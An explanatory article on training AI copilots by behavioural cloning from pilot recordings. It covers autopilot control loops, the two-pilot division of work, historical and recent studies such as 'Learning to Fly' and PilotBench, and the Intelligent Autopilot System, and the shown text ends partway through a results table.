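# Learning to Fly from Human Pilots, and the Safety Case for AI Copilots

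## What piloting involves and what automation already does

An AI copilot is a system that uses machine learning to advise an aircraft's pilot, to step in when the pilot needs help, or to fly while the pilot supervises. One way to build the flying part is to record human pilots' instrument readings and control inputs, then train a computer on those recordings until it responds much as the pilots did. Automatic flight dates back to 1912, when Lawrence Sperry invented the first autopilot. Hirschman notes in *Autopilot* (2022) that airline crews now often switch the autopilot on shortly after takeoff and off on final approach. The value of a learned copilot therefore depends on what it adds to the machines that already do much of the steering.

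### The controls, the instruments and the flight

A pilot steers an aeroplane with three sets of movable surfaces. Pulling back on the control column raises the elevator at the tail, which pushes the tail down and pitches the nose up. Moving the column or wheel sideways raises the aileron on one wing and lowers the one on the other, so one wing lifts more and the aircraft rolls. Pedals move the rudder on the upright fin to yaw the nose left or right. The throttle sets engine power. Flaps slide or hinge out from the back of the wing to add lift and drag, which lets the aircraft fly slowly enough to land. Trim, usually a small tab on the elevator, holds a surface in place so the pilot can stop pressing on the control.

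These controls interact. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the handbook for pilots published by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how an ordinary turn uses all three sets of surfaces. The ailerons bank the aircraft, but the lowered aileron also drags its wing back and swings the nose the wrong way, so the pilot adds rudder. A banked wing has to produce more lift than a level one, so the pilot also pulls back on the stick. The effect of a stick movement depends on speed too. At low airspeed the controls feel soft and the aircraft responds slowly, while at higher speeds they feel firmer and it responds faster. Extending the flaps may pitch the nose up on one type of aircraft and down on another. Pilots learn all this by practising on a particular type, whereas a computer has to get it from its designers or from data, and a controller that suits one aircraft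 at one speed may work badly on a different aircraft or at a different speed.

The pilot reads a handful of instruments to know what the aircraft is doing. The airspeed indicator shows speed through the air, and the altimeter uses air pressure to measure height. The attitude indicator shows pitch and bank against an artificial horizon. Others show the heading and the rate of climb or descent. Newer cockpits put all of these on one screen, the primary flight display. A learned controller typically takes as input a set of such readings from one moment, called an observation.

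Accident investigators need standard phases of flight so that they can compare records. CICTT's *Phase of Flight* (2013), from a joint team of the International Civil Aviation Organization and a US government and industry safety group, defines these phases. After taxiing, takeoff begins when the pilot applies takeoff power and ends at 35 feet above the runway. The initial climb lasts until the first planned power reduction or 1,000 feet, whichever comes first. The en route phase covers the rest of the climb, the cruise and the descent. For a flight on instruments, the approach begins at a published point in the airspace and ends at the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown. Landing covers the flare, the touchdown and the roll until the aircraft leaves the runway. A crew that is unhappy with an approach can add power and climb away, which pilots call a go-around.

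The phases of flight differ a good deal in the hand flying they require. Flight instructors teach hand flying as four basic manoeuvres (straight-and-level flight, turns, climbs and descents). The FAA's manual for instructors describes the end of a landing in a light aircraft, known as the flare, as a transition from descent to level flight while slowing down. A small error in cruise has little effect and the pilot has time to correct it, but in the flare the aircraft is a few feet above the ground and there is little time.

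### Holding an altitude

Feedback is the basic method of automatic control. To hold an altitude, for example, the autopilot compares the altitude the pilot has set with the altitude the sensors measure, and the difference is the error. Stephens explains in *How does altitude hold work on an aircraft autopilot?* that the system corrects an error by adjusting the elevator and usually the trim. The aircraft then climbs or descends, the sensors measure the new altitude, and the system compares again. A person flying by hand does the same thing by watching the altitude and moving the controls.

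How large should the correction be? A common answer is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It adds up three terms:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the present error, ∫e dt is the error accumulated over time, de/dt is how fast the error is changing, and u is the command. Engineers choose the three constants, called gains, to suit the aircraft.

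Suppose the pilot wants 5,000 feet, the altimeter reads 4,900 and the aircraft is climbing at 5 feet per second. The error is 100 feet, its rate of change is −5 feet per second, and the accumulated error has reached 200 foot-seconds. The gains, picked only for illustration, are Kp = 0.02, Ki = 0.001 and Kd = 0.1, and u is in degrees of nose-up pitch beyond the level-flight setting. The command is then 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 degrees. One second later the aircraft is at 4,906 feet, climbing at 7 feet per second. The error is now 94 feet, the accumulated error is about 294 foot-seconds, and the command falls to 1.88 + 0.29 − 0.7, or roughly 1.5 degrees.

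The proportional term pushes the aircraft towards the target altitude. The derivative term reduces the pitch command as the climb builds, which keeps the aircraft from shooting past 5,000 feet. The integral term corrects a persistent error, such as a steady sink from a badly trimmed aircraft, because even a small error adds up if it lasts. A faster controller, the inner loop, moves the elevator until the measured pitch matches the commanded 1.7 degrees.

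A controller of this kind responds only to the value it is set to hold. Altitude hold normally adjusts pitch but not thrust, so if the engine cannot supply enough power, the nose rises and the aircraft slows. Another FAA handbook chapter, *Automated Flight Control*, warns pilots that the related mode that holds a rate of climb will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift, if they select a rate the engine cannot support.

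### Autopilots and automatic landing

A full autopilot is a collection of such loops with a panel for choosing among them. The simplest autopilots control only the ailerons. More capable ones also control the elevator and rudder, and many large aircraft have an autothrottle to manage speed. The FAA distinguishes the flight director, which calculates the commands, from the servos, the electric motors that move the control surfaces. If the pilot dials in a heading of 270 degrees, the flight director uses the present heading and bank to calculate a direction of turn and a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. The servos then move the control surfaces to make the turn.

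The pilot sets the goal and has to check that the autopilot is following it. In heading mode, the autopilot holds the selected heading indefinitely, regardless of the route in the navigation computer. The ordinary navigation mode steers left and right, but the crew has to control altitude. Pilots also shouldn't push on the controls to help the autopilot, because it may treat the pressure as a disturbance and trim against it, sometimes to the limit. The FAA says that in "more than a few events" this has ended in loss of control and a crash.

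Automatic landing, or autoland, is the most advanced use of this method. According to Airbus's *Autoland Tests* (2023), the aircraft follows either an ILS or a GLS signal. ILS uses a pair of radio beams from the runway, one for left and right and one for the descent path, while GLS relies on satellite positions that a ground station corrects. Tuning the system is slow because weight, balance, wind, altitude and runway slope all affect it, and Airbus flies a very large number of test approaches before certification. Norden's *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, published in Airbus's safety magazine in 2011, dates the first fully automatic landing with airline passengers to January 1969 at Paris-Orly, though a later Airbus presentation gives 1968.

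Norden also reports that one European airline made 725 automatic landings over three years, of which five were counted as unsuccessful, none with significant consequences. These figures cover only one operator and come through the manufacturer. The failure rate of one in 145 landings is tolerable only because two pilots are there to take over.

Norden describes cases in which pilots had to take over from the autopilot. On an approach to Singapore, the beam went wrong for about ten seconds and a red warning lit at roughly 200 feet. The crew, who could see the runway, disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. At New York's JFK airport, a crew practised an autoland in good visibility with a crosswind of about 22 knots, against a limit of 23. They were still too fast at 500 feet. Just before they landed, another jet took off from the same runway, and the beam wavered. Their aircraft drifted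 right of the centreline, touched down, veered left and struck two runway lights before they brought it back by applying full right pedal and disconnecting the autopilot. Norden concludes that the crew should take over decisively as soon as things go wrong, rather than try to assist the autopilot. The system did not take into account that the wind was close to its limit or that the approach was untidy, so the pilots had to judge both.

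Regulators' rules account for automation's dependence on people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of landing system. A fail-passive system leaves the aircraft under control when it fails, but the pilot must finish the landing or go around. A fail-operational system continues to work after a first failure, and EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires that its total loss be "extremely remote" below the alert height, the height near the ground below which the landing continues despite a first failure. Airbus (2019), in a presentation on low-visibility operations, describes the crew as the back-up for a fail-passive system and redundancy, meaning duplicate equipment, as the back-up for a fail-operational one. Both kinds need suitable guidance from the ground. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* lists the acceptable signals for landing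 in the worst visibility, and neither system can be used to land in fog on a runway without one of them.

Autoland handles the last few hundred feet of the descent and much of the roll along the runway. The crew still decides where to land and whether the weather, the runway and the state of the aircraft permit an automatic landing. Crews also normally fly the takeoff themselves, although some newer systems automate it.

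### The work of two pilots

A recording of the controls captures a pilot's steering best and misses much of the rest of the job. Pilots also plan the route and fuel, talk to air traffic control, work through checklists, and decide what to do about weather, a sick passenger or a warning light. When something breaks, they have to work out what, and sometimes no written procedure fits the problem.

Airlines divide this work between two people. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Captain and first officer are ranks, and either can do either job on a given flight. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is guidance for airlines, treats the pilot flying as always controlling the aircraft, whether the autopilot is on or off. Tasks unrelated to the path, such as sending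 a message to the company, should go to the pilot monitoring where possible. Both pilots must be able to fly the aircraft by hand.

The monitoring pilot follows a set procedure for intervening. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gives the example of an aircraft slightly above its descent path. The monitoring pilot calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and adjusts the descent. If two such calls in a row get no response and safety requires it, the monitoring pilot announces a takeover and goes around. The procedure catches both mistakes and cases where the pilot flying has become incapacitated without obvious signs.

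In 2003 the FAA began to prefer "pilot monitoring" to the older "pilot not flying", on the view that a title should describe what someone does. Monitoring is hard to do well. An advisory committee to the FAA names Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as the clearest examples of accidents in which poor monitoring played a part. The FAA cited an earlier incident when it reviewed its autopilot certification policy. The crew of a large aeroplane cruising at about 31,000 feet noticed failure lights on the navigation system, checked their other instruments, and found that they were already in a steep bank. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and came close to the speed of sound before they recovered it, but nobody was hurt.

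Any new automation that takes over the steering frees a pilot's hands but adds one more thing to monitor, and crews have sometimes failed at monitoring. The FAA already treats confusion about which autopilot mode is active as a known weakness that deserves special attention.

### Learned control and the three kinds of AI copilot

Engineers write and tune the control rule for a conventional autopilot, while a computer works out the rule for a learned one. Researchers call this learned rule a policy, and it maps each observation to a control action. The policy may move the control surfaces directly, or it may only set a target pitch or bank angle, which a conventional inner control loop then tracks.

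Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the action a pilot took for each recorded observation. Each recorded flight or manoeuvre is a demonstration, and the policy can learn only from situations that pilots happened to record. Reinforcement learning can do without pilots. The policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and training favours whatever raises a numerical score. Behavioural cloning needs no such score, but for reinforcement learning somebody has to write one that captures good flying and build a simulator that behaves enough like the aircraft.

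People use "AI copilot" for at least three roles, which differ in who moves the controls. An advising system doesn't move the controls. It might suggest an airport to divert to or point out that an approach is too fast, and the pilot can ignore it. An intervening system lets the pilot fly but briefly takes the controls when danger looks close. A supervised system has the controls continuously, while the pilot watches and can take them back.

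The harm an error does depends on the system's role. Bad advice distracts the pilot, and does more harm if the pilot believes it. A system that intervenes can fail to act, which leaves the pilot no worse off than without it unless the pilot was relying on it. It can also act wrongly and counteract the inputs of a pilot who had the aircraft under control. When the system flies and the pilot supervises, the pilot has to notice an error before correcting it, so the monitoring problem applies here too.

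CNN's 2026 report *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a system flying under a pilot's supervision. Merlin Labs, a US start-up, flew a reporter over Rhode Island in an experimental Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls. When he said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to its new course, and it later flew the approach in a slight crosswind and landed. Merlin had automated the steering and some of the radio work, but a person still approved the turn. CNN mentions a language-processing model for the radio but doesn't explain how Merlin built the part that moves the controls, so the flight isn't evidence that the system learned by copying pilots.

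## Recording pilots and learning control from the record

Behavioural cloning learns from a log in which each row records the instrument readings and control positions at one moment. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this assumes that the pilot acted correctly and that the correct action can be determined from what the row contains. Researchers can choose good pilots to record, but it is harder to ensure that each row includes whatever the pilot was responding to.

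### What goes into a row

In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Goktas Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) wanted a program that could fly aerobatic manoeuvres in place of test pilots, who are few and whose time is expensive. Their data table has 39,480 rows, from 56 simulated runs of 705 rows each. Each row has 18 values, including airspeed, pitch, bank, heading, rotation speed about each axis, position, and the throttle, elevator, aileron and rudder settings.

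Turkish Aerospace Industries supplied the original pilot demonstrations, and the researchers extracted how fast the aircraft rotated during each manoeuvre. For those runs, a conventional controller then reproduced the rotations in a simulated F-16 at a range of speeds and altitudes. The elevator and aileron settings in the table therefore came from the controller rather than the pilots.

An easier task needs much less data. *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (Guevarra, Das and colleagues, 2022) used 25 demonstrations of expert pilots flying straight and level in the X-Plane simulator. Each demonstration lasted 30 seconds and was towards a different heading, for a total of 12.5 minutes. The policy output only the pitch and roll positions of the control column, and the team used it to point out students' mistakes rather than to fly an aircraft.

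The table below is invented. It shows a light aircraft in level flight, logged ten times a second, as a gust starts to roll it to the right. Stick positions run from −1 to 1, and a negative sideways value means left.

| Time (s) | Airspeed (kt) | Altitude (ft) | Pitch (°) | Bank to the right (°) | Heading (°) | Stick, fore and aft | Stick, sideways | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
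| 0.0 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 90.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 90.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 90.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 90.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 90.4 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 90.5 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.65 |

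The columns from airspeed to heading are the observation, and the last three are the action. At ten rows per second, an hour of flying produces 36,000 rows, most of them nearly identical to the row before.

### Fitting the policy to the pilot

Training needs a single number for how badly the policy matches the pilot. Guevarra and colleagues use the standard one, the squared difference between the two actions, added up over all the rows:

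L(θ) = Σ ‖πθ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖², summed over i = 1, …, N

Here i is the row number and N is the number of rows. The observation in row i is oᵢ, and aᵢ is the action the pilot took, a list with one number for each control. The policy is π, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, so πθ(oᵢ) is the action the policy gives for that observation. The double bars and the square mean that the difference between the two actions is squared for each control and the results are added. L is the total, called the loss, and training changes θ step by step to make L smaller.

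In the row at 0.5 seconds, the pilot's action is 0.00 fore and aft, −0.30 sideways and 0.65 throttle. If a half-trained policy gives 0.05, −0.10 and 0.65, the differences are 0.05, 0.20 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.0025 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.0425. Each of the other rows adds its own sum of squares to the total.

If the same observation appears in the log with different actions, the policy with the smallest squared loss outputs their average. Suppose half the recorded pilots turned left around a storm cloud and half turned right, all with the same instrument readings at the start of the turn. That policy would average their turns and fly straight into the cloud.

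The loss also has no term for whether the aircraft gets where it is going. Bonner and Kirchner (2026) illustrate this problem in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*. They recorded a person using a joystick to bring a simulated quadcopter to rest over a marker, and fitted a simple mathematical model of the pilot. In their example, the quadcopter never settled at the marker when the model was fitted to the joystick commands alone. It did settle when they chose the model so that the quadcopter's movement matched the recorded movement. They used only six 15-second runs with motion along one line, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

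### The half-second problem

The invented table doesn't account for the time a pilot needs to notice a roll and move a hand. The pilot pushes the stick left at 0.5 seconds, when the bank has reached 6.5 degrees. If reacting takes half a second, that push is a response to the 2-degree bank at 0.0 seconds. At ten rows a second, the log therefore pairs the push with an observation five rows too late.

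A policy trained on the unmodified log will learn to keep the stick centred at 2 degrees of bank and push at 6.5. It may also learn to push left with the wings level, because at the end of the correction the pilot may still be holding the stick over for a moment after the wings have come level.

Moving the control columns up by five rows before training puts the push beside the 2-degree bank that prompted it. The right number of rows is hard to choose. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, put the response to a sudden event at a second or more, which is at least ten rows, and add that it varies considerably. In ordinary flying, though, pilots often anticipate where the aircraft will be and prepare the movement in advance, so the right shift may be close to zero. The log doesn't show which event a pilot was reacting to. A single fixed shift is therefore a compromise,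 but it seems worthwhile, since Isaac and Sammut report in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* that their system improved when they compensated for reaction time and for pilots' anticipation of the next goal.

### What the instruments leave out

Pilots respond to many cues that the flight log doesn't record. When landing by eye, a pilot watches the shape and position of the runway through the windscreen, but the log has only an altitude and perhaps a distance. Pilots also feel the aircraft through the seat and the stick. An accelerometer can record some of this, but stick positions don't show how hard the pilot had to pull.

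Radio calls explain pilot actions that the rest of the flight record may not. If an air traffic controller tells a pilot to turn, a log without the call shows only that the pilot suddenly banked out of steady flight. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test built from recordings of real training flights, cites earlier work in which adding air traffic control messages cut the error in forecasts of an aircraft's path by more than 20%. A policy that has to produce the turn itself needs those messages at least as much as a forecasting model does.

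The pilot's intent is the hardest thing to recover from a flight record. An aircraft at 2,000 feet and 90 knots may be about to climb, turn or descend to land, and the readings would be the same in each case. If researchers know the pilot's goal, such as a target heading, they can add a column for it. Otherwise they have to divide the flight into parts with one goal each, as the best-known early study did.

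### "Learning to Fly", 1992

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log what a person did with the controls. They ran a learning program on the log and put the resulting rules back into the simulator as an autopilot. These details come from the team's own later account, by Bain and Sammut.

Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right to a heading of about 330 degrees, turned left back towards the airfield, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. They controlled the elevator and ailerons with a mouse and the thrust and flaps with keys. Nobody used the rudder. The simulator recorded a row of data only when the pilot changed a control. Each flight produced up to 1,000 rows, for a total of about 90,000.

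Each row held the aircraft's angles and rates of rotation, its airspeed, climb rate, altitude, fuel and distance from the runway, whether it was on the ground or stalled, and the control settings. No column recorded the scenery, although the pilots used it. They steered the right turn towards a point in the landscape, began the left turn at the last grid line on the ground, and were advised to aim for a spot near the start of the runway when descending. The distance columns could stand in for the scenery because it was the same on every flight.

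The log needed cleaning before the computer could learn from it. Every push on the stick ends with a return to the centre, and the simulator had recorded all the positions in between, so small stick movements could have outnumbered the rest. A filter kept only the points where the stick held steady or reached an extreme. To account for the pilots' reaction time, the simulator paired each action with the state of the aircraft a short while earlier. The finished autopilot waited about as long before it moved a control.

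The learned rules were decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests that end in an action. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and used a program called C4.5 to build a tree for each of the four controls in each stage, making 28 trees per pilot. They kept the three pilots' data separate because people fly the same plan differently. One pilot may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle, for example, and another with small movements of the elevator. C4.5 could only choose between labels, so the researchers divided each control's range into bands such as "pitch up 1" and "pitch up 5". Hand-written code worked out which stage the flight had reached and switched to that stage's trees.

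Some of the trees were very simple. One pilot's elevator rule for takeoff was to pull back hard if the aircraft was moving and the nose was at 4 degrees or less, and otherwise to hold the stick level. Because of the built-in delay, the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle. In a simplified version of the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft until the wings had tilted by 8 degrees, and a separate tree pulled the nose up whenever the tilt passed 2 degrees. The two trees were not linked, but the bank from the first triggered the second, and together they produced the coordinated turn that student pilots have to practise.

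The autopilot flew the plan very smoothly through to the landing. A human log is full of slips, and of corrections needed only because the pilot's attention had wandered. These follow no regular pattern, so they end up in small branches of the tree that cover only a few rows. The researchers cut such branches back step by step until the aircraft no longer flew properly, then kept the smallest tree that still worked. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect". It is plausible, and Goktas Sever and colleagues describe a later clone that flew an aerobatic half-loop and roll without a human pilot's oscillations. But some of the smoothness in the 1992 study must have come from the autopilot setting each control to the average of its last several commands, which would have smoothed almost any set of rules.

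The clones had serious drawbacks. They could fail completely in situations outside the recorded flights, and their rules were hard for a person to check. The code for takeoff was 221 lines long, and the code for landing was 8,542.

Bain and Sammut responded with a newer program that learned what each control does to the aircraft separately from what the pilot was trying to achieve. It couldn't learn a control's effect from a log of control changes alone, so they sampled the flight data about every 0.2 seconds instead. The new takeoff rules came from one recorded flight rather than 30 and took 65 lines. The landing rules came from five flights and took 680 lines. They produced a reasonable approach but, unlike the 1992 clone, did not land the aircraft. The main selling point of the later Intelligent Autopilot System, which learned to fly a simulated airliner, was that it needed very few demonstrations.

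### Recordings from real flights

All the demonstrations so far come from simulators or passed through one. A simulator can log every quantity exactly, including the position of every control, and researchers can test the policy in the same program that produced the data. The 1992 clone flew from the same runway and over the same scenery as the pilots it learned from. Testing in a simulator makes experiments cheap and crashes harmless, but success there is weak evidence of how the policy would fly a real aircraft.

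Recordings from real flights are messier. For *PilotBench*, Wu and colleagues collected 38 hours and 18 minutes of data in ten days, from 31 circuits of an airfield in a Diamond DA40 and 22 instructional flights in a Cessna 172N, both light single-engine aircraft. The sensors took 20 readings a second, which the team reduced to ten and arranged in 34 columns. Where the air data dropped out for more than 0.8 seconds, they filled the gap by repeating the last value. They discarded 1.7% of the data for poor satellite positions or inconsistent motion readings. Labels for the phase of flight were missing in 45% of cases, so the team added them using rules, a learning program and expert checks. The finished dataset has 708 flight segments covering nine phases of the circuit, from the climb after takeoff to the final approach.

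Wu and colleagues print a sample row that includes the battery charge and the number of satellites in view, but no stick, throttle or flap position. Ordinary behavioural cloning needs the pilot's actions in its loss, so it can't train a policy on this data. The pitch and bank recorded a moment later could serve as targets for a conventional inner loop, but that replaces the pilot's input with a guess based on its result. The flights also stay within a small area, in good visibility, with an oval pattern about 4 kilometres across.

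*PilotBench* tests how well a model can predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from recent flight data. Wu and colleagues tested 41 large language models, the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots. They then compared two of them, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, each prompted in several styles, with three programs designed to forecast a series of numbers.

The best specialised forecaster, FlightPatchNet, had an average error of 7.01. In the direct comparison, the language models had errors between 11.28 and 13.59, or 61% to 94% higher. In the trial of all 41, Qwen3-32B had the lowest error at 9.54, still 36% above FlightPatchNet's. The paper gives these errors without a unit, and the predictions mix feet, knots and degrees, so readers can use them to rank the models but not to tell how many feet off a predicted altitude was.

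The gap between the language models and FlightPatchNet, the specialised program, widened when the aircraft was changing several things at once. In cruise and descent, all the models had errors of 7 to 10. In the climb and on approach, the language models' errors rose above 13, while FlightPatchNet's stayed below 8. Wu and colleagues infer that the language models have a brittle grasp of the physics. FlightPatchNet's steady results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that no model could predict those phases well. But a forecaster of that type has to be fitted to flight data beforehand, and most of the language models probably worked from the prompt alone, so the difference may also come from that fitting.

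*PilotBench* reports that language models lose precision but follow instructions 86% to 89% of the time. In its scoring formula, following instructions means filling in every field of a form with valid values in the right format. The paper doesn't measure whether a model turns left when air traffic control tells it to, which a pilot would want to know.

### Why a good forecast is not good flying

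A forecasting model's mistakes have no effect on the aircraft. If it predicts 2,400 feet and the pilot is at 2,450, the next prediction still starts from 2,450. A policy controls the aircraft, so its mistakes change the aircraft's position and what the policy observes next. This is how small errors can build up in a policy trained to copy pilots. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which has language models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, accordingly classes *PilotBench* as a test of prediction.

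Equally accurate forecasts can differ in how safe they would be to rely on. In *FLY-EVAL++*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on the same flights and scored safety separately, by whether errors in airspeed, altitude or climb rate were large enough to matter to a pilot. In the comparison in the paper's text, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 91.8% for accuracy, but they scored 64.5% and 92.7% respectively for safety. Forecasts also got worse when the models predicted more than four seconds ahead. The study compared language models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones have caught up with specialised forecasters. Wu, Fang and colleagues warn against using any of them for real-time flight control without extensive further testing and regulatory approval.

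Predicting the action instead of the aircraft's path doesn't remove the problem. *Aero-VPA* (2026) trained a policy for agile flight by behavioural cloning. The policy's inputs included a camera image, a goal and its own last command. On 5,000 moments from expert flights not used in training, its typical error was only 0.02 metres per second. But it completed none of the 60 missions it flew, crashing in just over half and running out of time in the rest.

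To find out why, the researchers swapped one input at a time for the same input from a different moment. Swapping the image or the goal changed the policy's command by only 0.01 metres per second, while swapping the last command changed it by 0.85. The policy was repeating its last command and making almost no use of the image or the goal. On the expert flights the last command was almost always within 0.02 metres per second of the next one, so copying it gave nearly the right answer and no test on recorded data could reveal the fault. The invented table has the same pattern, with the sideways stick position changing in only one row. A new policy that was not given the last command copied the measured speed instead, and it crashed in 70% of its missions.

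## An airliner flown in simulation after one demonstration

The *Aero-VPA* policy crashed because it had learned to repeat its own last command, which matched the recordings almost perfectly. The Intelligent Autopilot System, developed by Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley at University College London, is unlikely to learn that fault because it divides the flying among many small neural networks. Most of them take in a single number, such as how far the aircraft is below its target altitude.

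Baomar and Bentley (2021), in *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners beyond the current limits*, claim that one demonstration by an airline captain was enough to teach their system to fly a simulated airliner between two airports, and that the system can land in weather beyond the abilities of modern autopilots and experienced pilots. Whether one demonstration was enough depends on how much of the flying one counts as learned from the captain. The claim about weather goes beyond the tests.

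### The flight from Heathrow to Birmingham

Khalid Al Hashmi, an Oman Air captain with more than 9,000 hours of flying, used a Logitech stick and throttle to fly a Boeing 787 in the X-Plane simulator. He made one flight, taking off from London Heathrow, cruising at 10,000 feet and landing in Birmingham.

The simulated aircraft's own autopilot steered for much of the flight. He flew the takeoff by hand, with the nose at 15 degrees, and then switched on the autopilot, which climbed to 10,000 feet, held 240 knots and followed the route. On the way down he reduced its speed setting to 205 knots and later to 150, and extended the flaps in steps. He disconnected it at around 1,500 feet and flew the rest by hand, which would take a little under two minutes on a standard 3-degree descent at 150 knots.

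The captain therefore flew the takeoff and the last two minutes before touchdown, and set the flaps. The captain had used the autopilot to control altitude, climb rate and speed, so Baomar and Bentley compare their system with the autopilot on those tasks. If the networks for those tasks learned from this flight, they learned mostly from a conventional controller tuned by engineers. This is still learning from demonstration, but it only weakly supports the claim that the system learned an experienced pilot's skills.

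The flaps show most clearly that the system copied the captain's own choices. One network takes the height above the ground and the phase of flight, and outputs a flap setting. On the approach, the captain selected the flaps 5 setting at 3,450 feet and full flaps at 1,890. Over ten flights, the network selected them at 3,452 and 1,886 feet on average. But the network has no speed input, so it would extend the flaps even if the aircraft were still too fast at 3,450 feet.

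### Twenty-two networks and a hand-written manager

The system has 22 networks, each with one task. The 2021 paper describes 13 of them, which handle pitch, altitude, speed, flaps, roll, heading and the descent path. The rest handle brakes, landing gear, emergencies and other tasks. Each network has a single hidden layer between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and passes the result through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

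Baomar and Bentley trained the Intelligent Autopilot System by ordinary behavioural cloning, aiming for an average squared error below 0.01. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, described the method as inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the goal behind a pilot's actions. Baomar and Bentley correct this description, because their system doesn't infer goals; its designers and users set them.

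In flight, X-Plane sends out the aircraft's readings every 0.1 seconds. The software feeds each active network its input and sends the resulting commands back to the simulator at the same rate.

A program called the flight manager decides which networks are active. It doesn't learn anything. It checks the speed, the altitude and the distance to the next waypoint to work out which phase the flight has reached, and it sets the course. It also sets the target speed and altitude, unless the user has already chosen them. To find where the descent should begin, it uses a rule of thumb:

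distance in nautical miles = (cruise altitude − altitude to reach) / 100 / descent angle

To descend from 10,000 feet to 1,000 feet at 3 degrees, the aircraft has to start 30 nautical miles out (9,000 / 100 / 3).

Sammut and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 1992, with hand-written code that switched between decision trees at each stage of the flight. In both systems, people divided the flight into parts and decided which readings mattered for each control. Baomar and Bentley simplified the learning further by giving most of their networks one input and one output. One flight can be enough to fit a curve that simple, which largely explains why their system needed only one demonstration.

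### From an altitude error to a trim command

Two networks work in a chain to hold an altitude. The altitude network takes the difference between the desired and actual altitude and outputs a desired climb rate. The trim network takes the difference between that climb rate and the actual one, and outputs a command for the elevator trim, which raises or lowers the nose.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the altitude network has learned this curve, where e is the altitude error in feet and r is the desired climb rate in feet per minute:

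r = 2,000 × tanh(e / 500)

Suppose also that the trim network outputs 0.0001 of nose-up trim for each foot per minute of missing climb rate.

The aircraft is at 9,800 feet, climbing at 300 feet per minute toward a target of 10,000 feet. The 200-foot altitude error gives a desired climb rate of 2,000 × tanh(0.4), or about 760 feet per minute. The aircraft is climbing 460 feet per minute too slowly, so the trim command is 0.046 nose-up.

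A little later the aircraft is at 9,900 feet and climbing at 600 feet per minute. The error is now 100 feet and the desired climb rate is about 395 feet per minute, so the aircraft is climbing about 205 feet per minute too fast. The trim command becomes about 0.02 nose-down, although the aircraft is still below its target. This keeps it from overshooting 10,000 feet.

The derivative term in a PID controller does the same job, and for small errors the two designs are nearly identical. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so each network simply multiplies its input by a constant. Call the constants K₁ for the altitude network and K₂ for the trim network, and let c be the actual climb rate. The trim command is then:

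u = K₂ × (K₁ × e − c) = K₁K₂ × e − K₂ × c

When the target altitude is fixed, the error shrinks as fast as the aircraft climbs, so −c is the rate of change of the error. The formula is the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller, with gains fitted to data rather than chosen by an engineer. For large errors tanh flattens out, so in this example an aircraft 8,000 feet too low gets a desired climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute instead of the 32,000 that a straight line would give.

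Working with errors also lets the system fly at altitudes missing from the demonstration, which cruised at 10,000 feet. A network that took the raw altimeter reading would have had no examples to learn from at 32,000 feet, but being 200 feet low gives the altitude network the same input at either height. Wind also enters most of these networks only as an error in path or speed, so there is good reason to expect the system to tolerate some weather missing from the recording. The gains may still not suit the new conditions, particularly at a very different airspeed.

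### Holding pitch, altitude, climb rate and speed

Baomar and Bentley tested how closely the system held its targets. They compared it with the captain for takeoff pitch, with the autopilot and the captain together for the calm approach, and with the autopilot alone for everything else. The table gives the average for each test, with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings varied, in brackets.

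| Quantity | Target | Learned system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff pitch (°) | 15 | 15.24 (0.60) | 15.17 (0.07) |
| Altitude (ft) | 4,000 | 4,000.4 (0.5) | 4,000.3 (0.1) |
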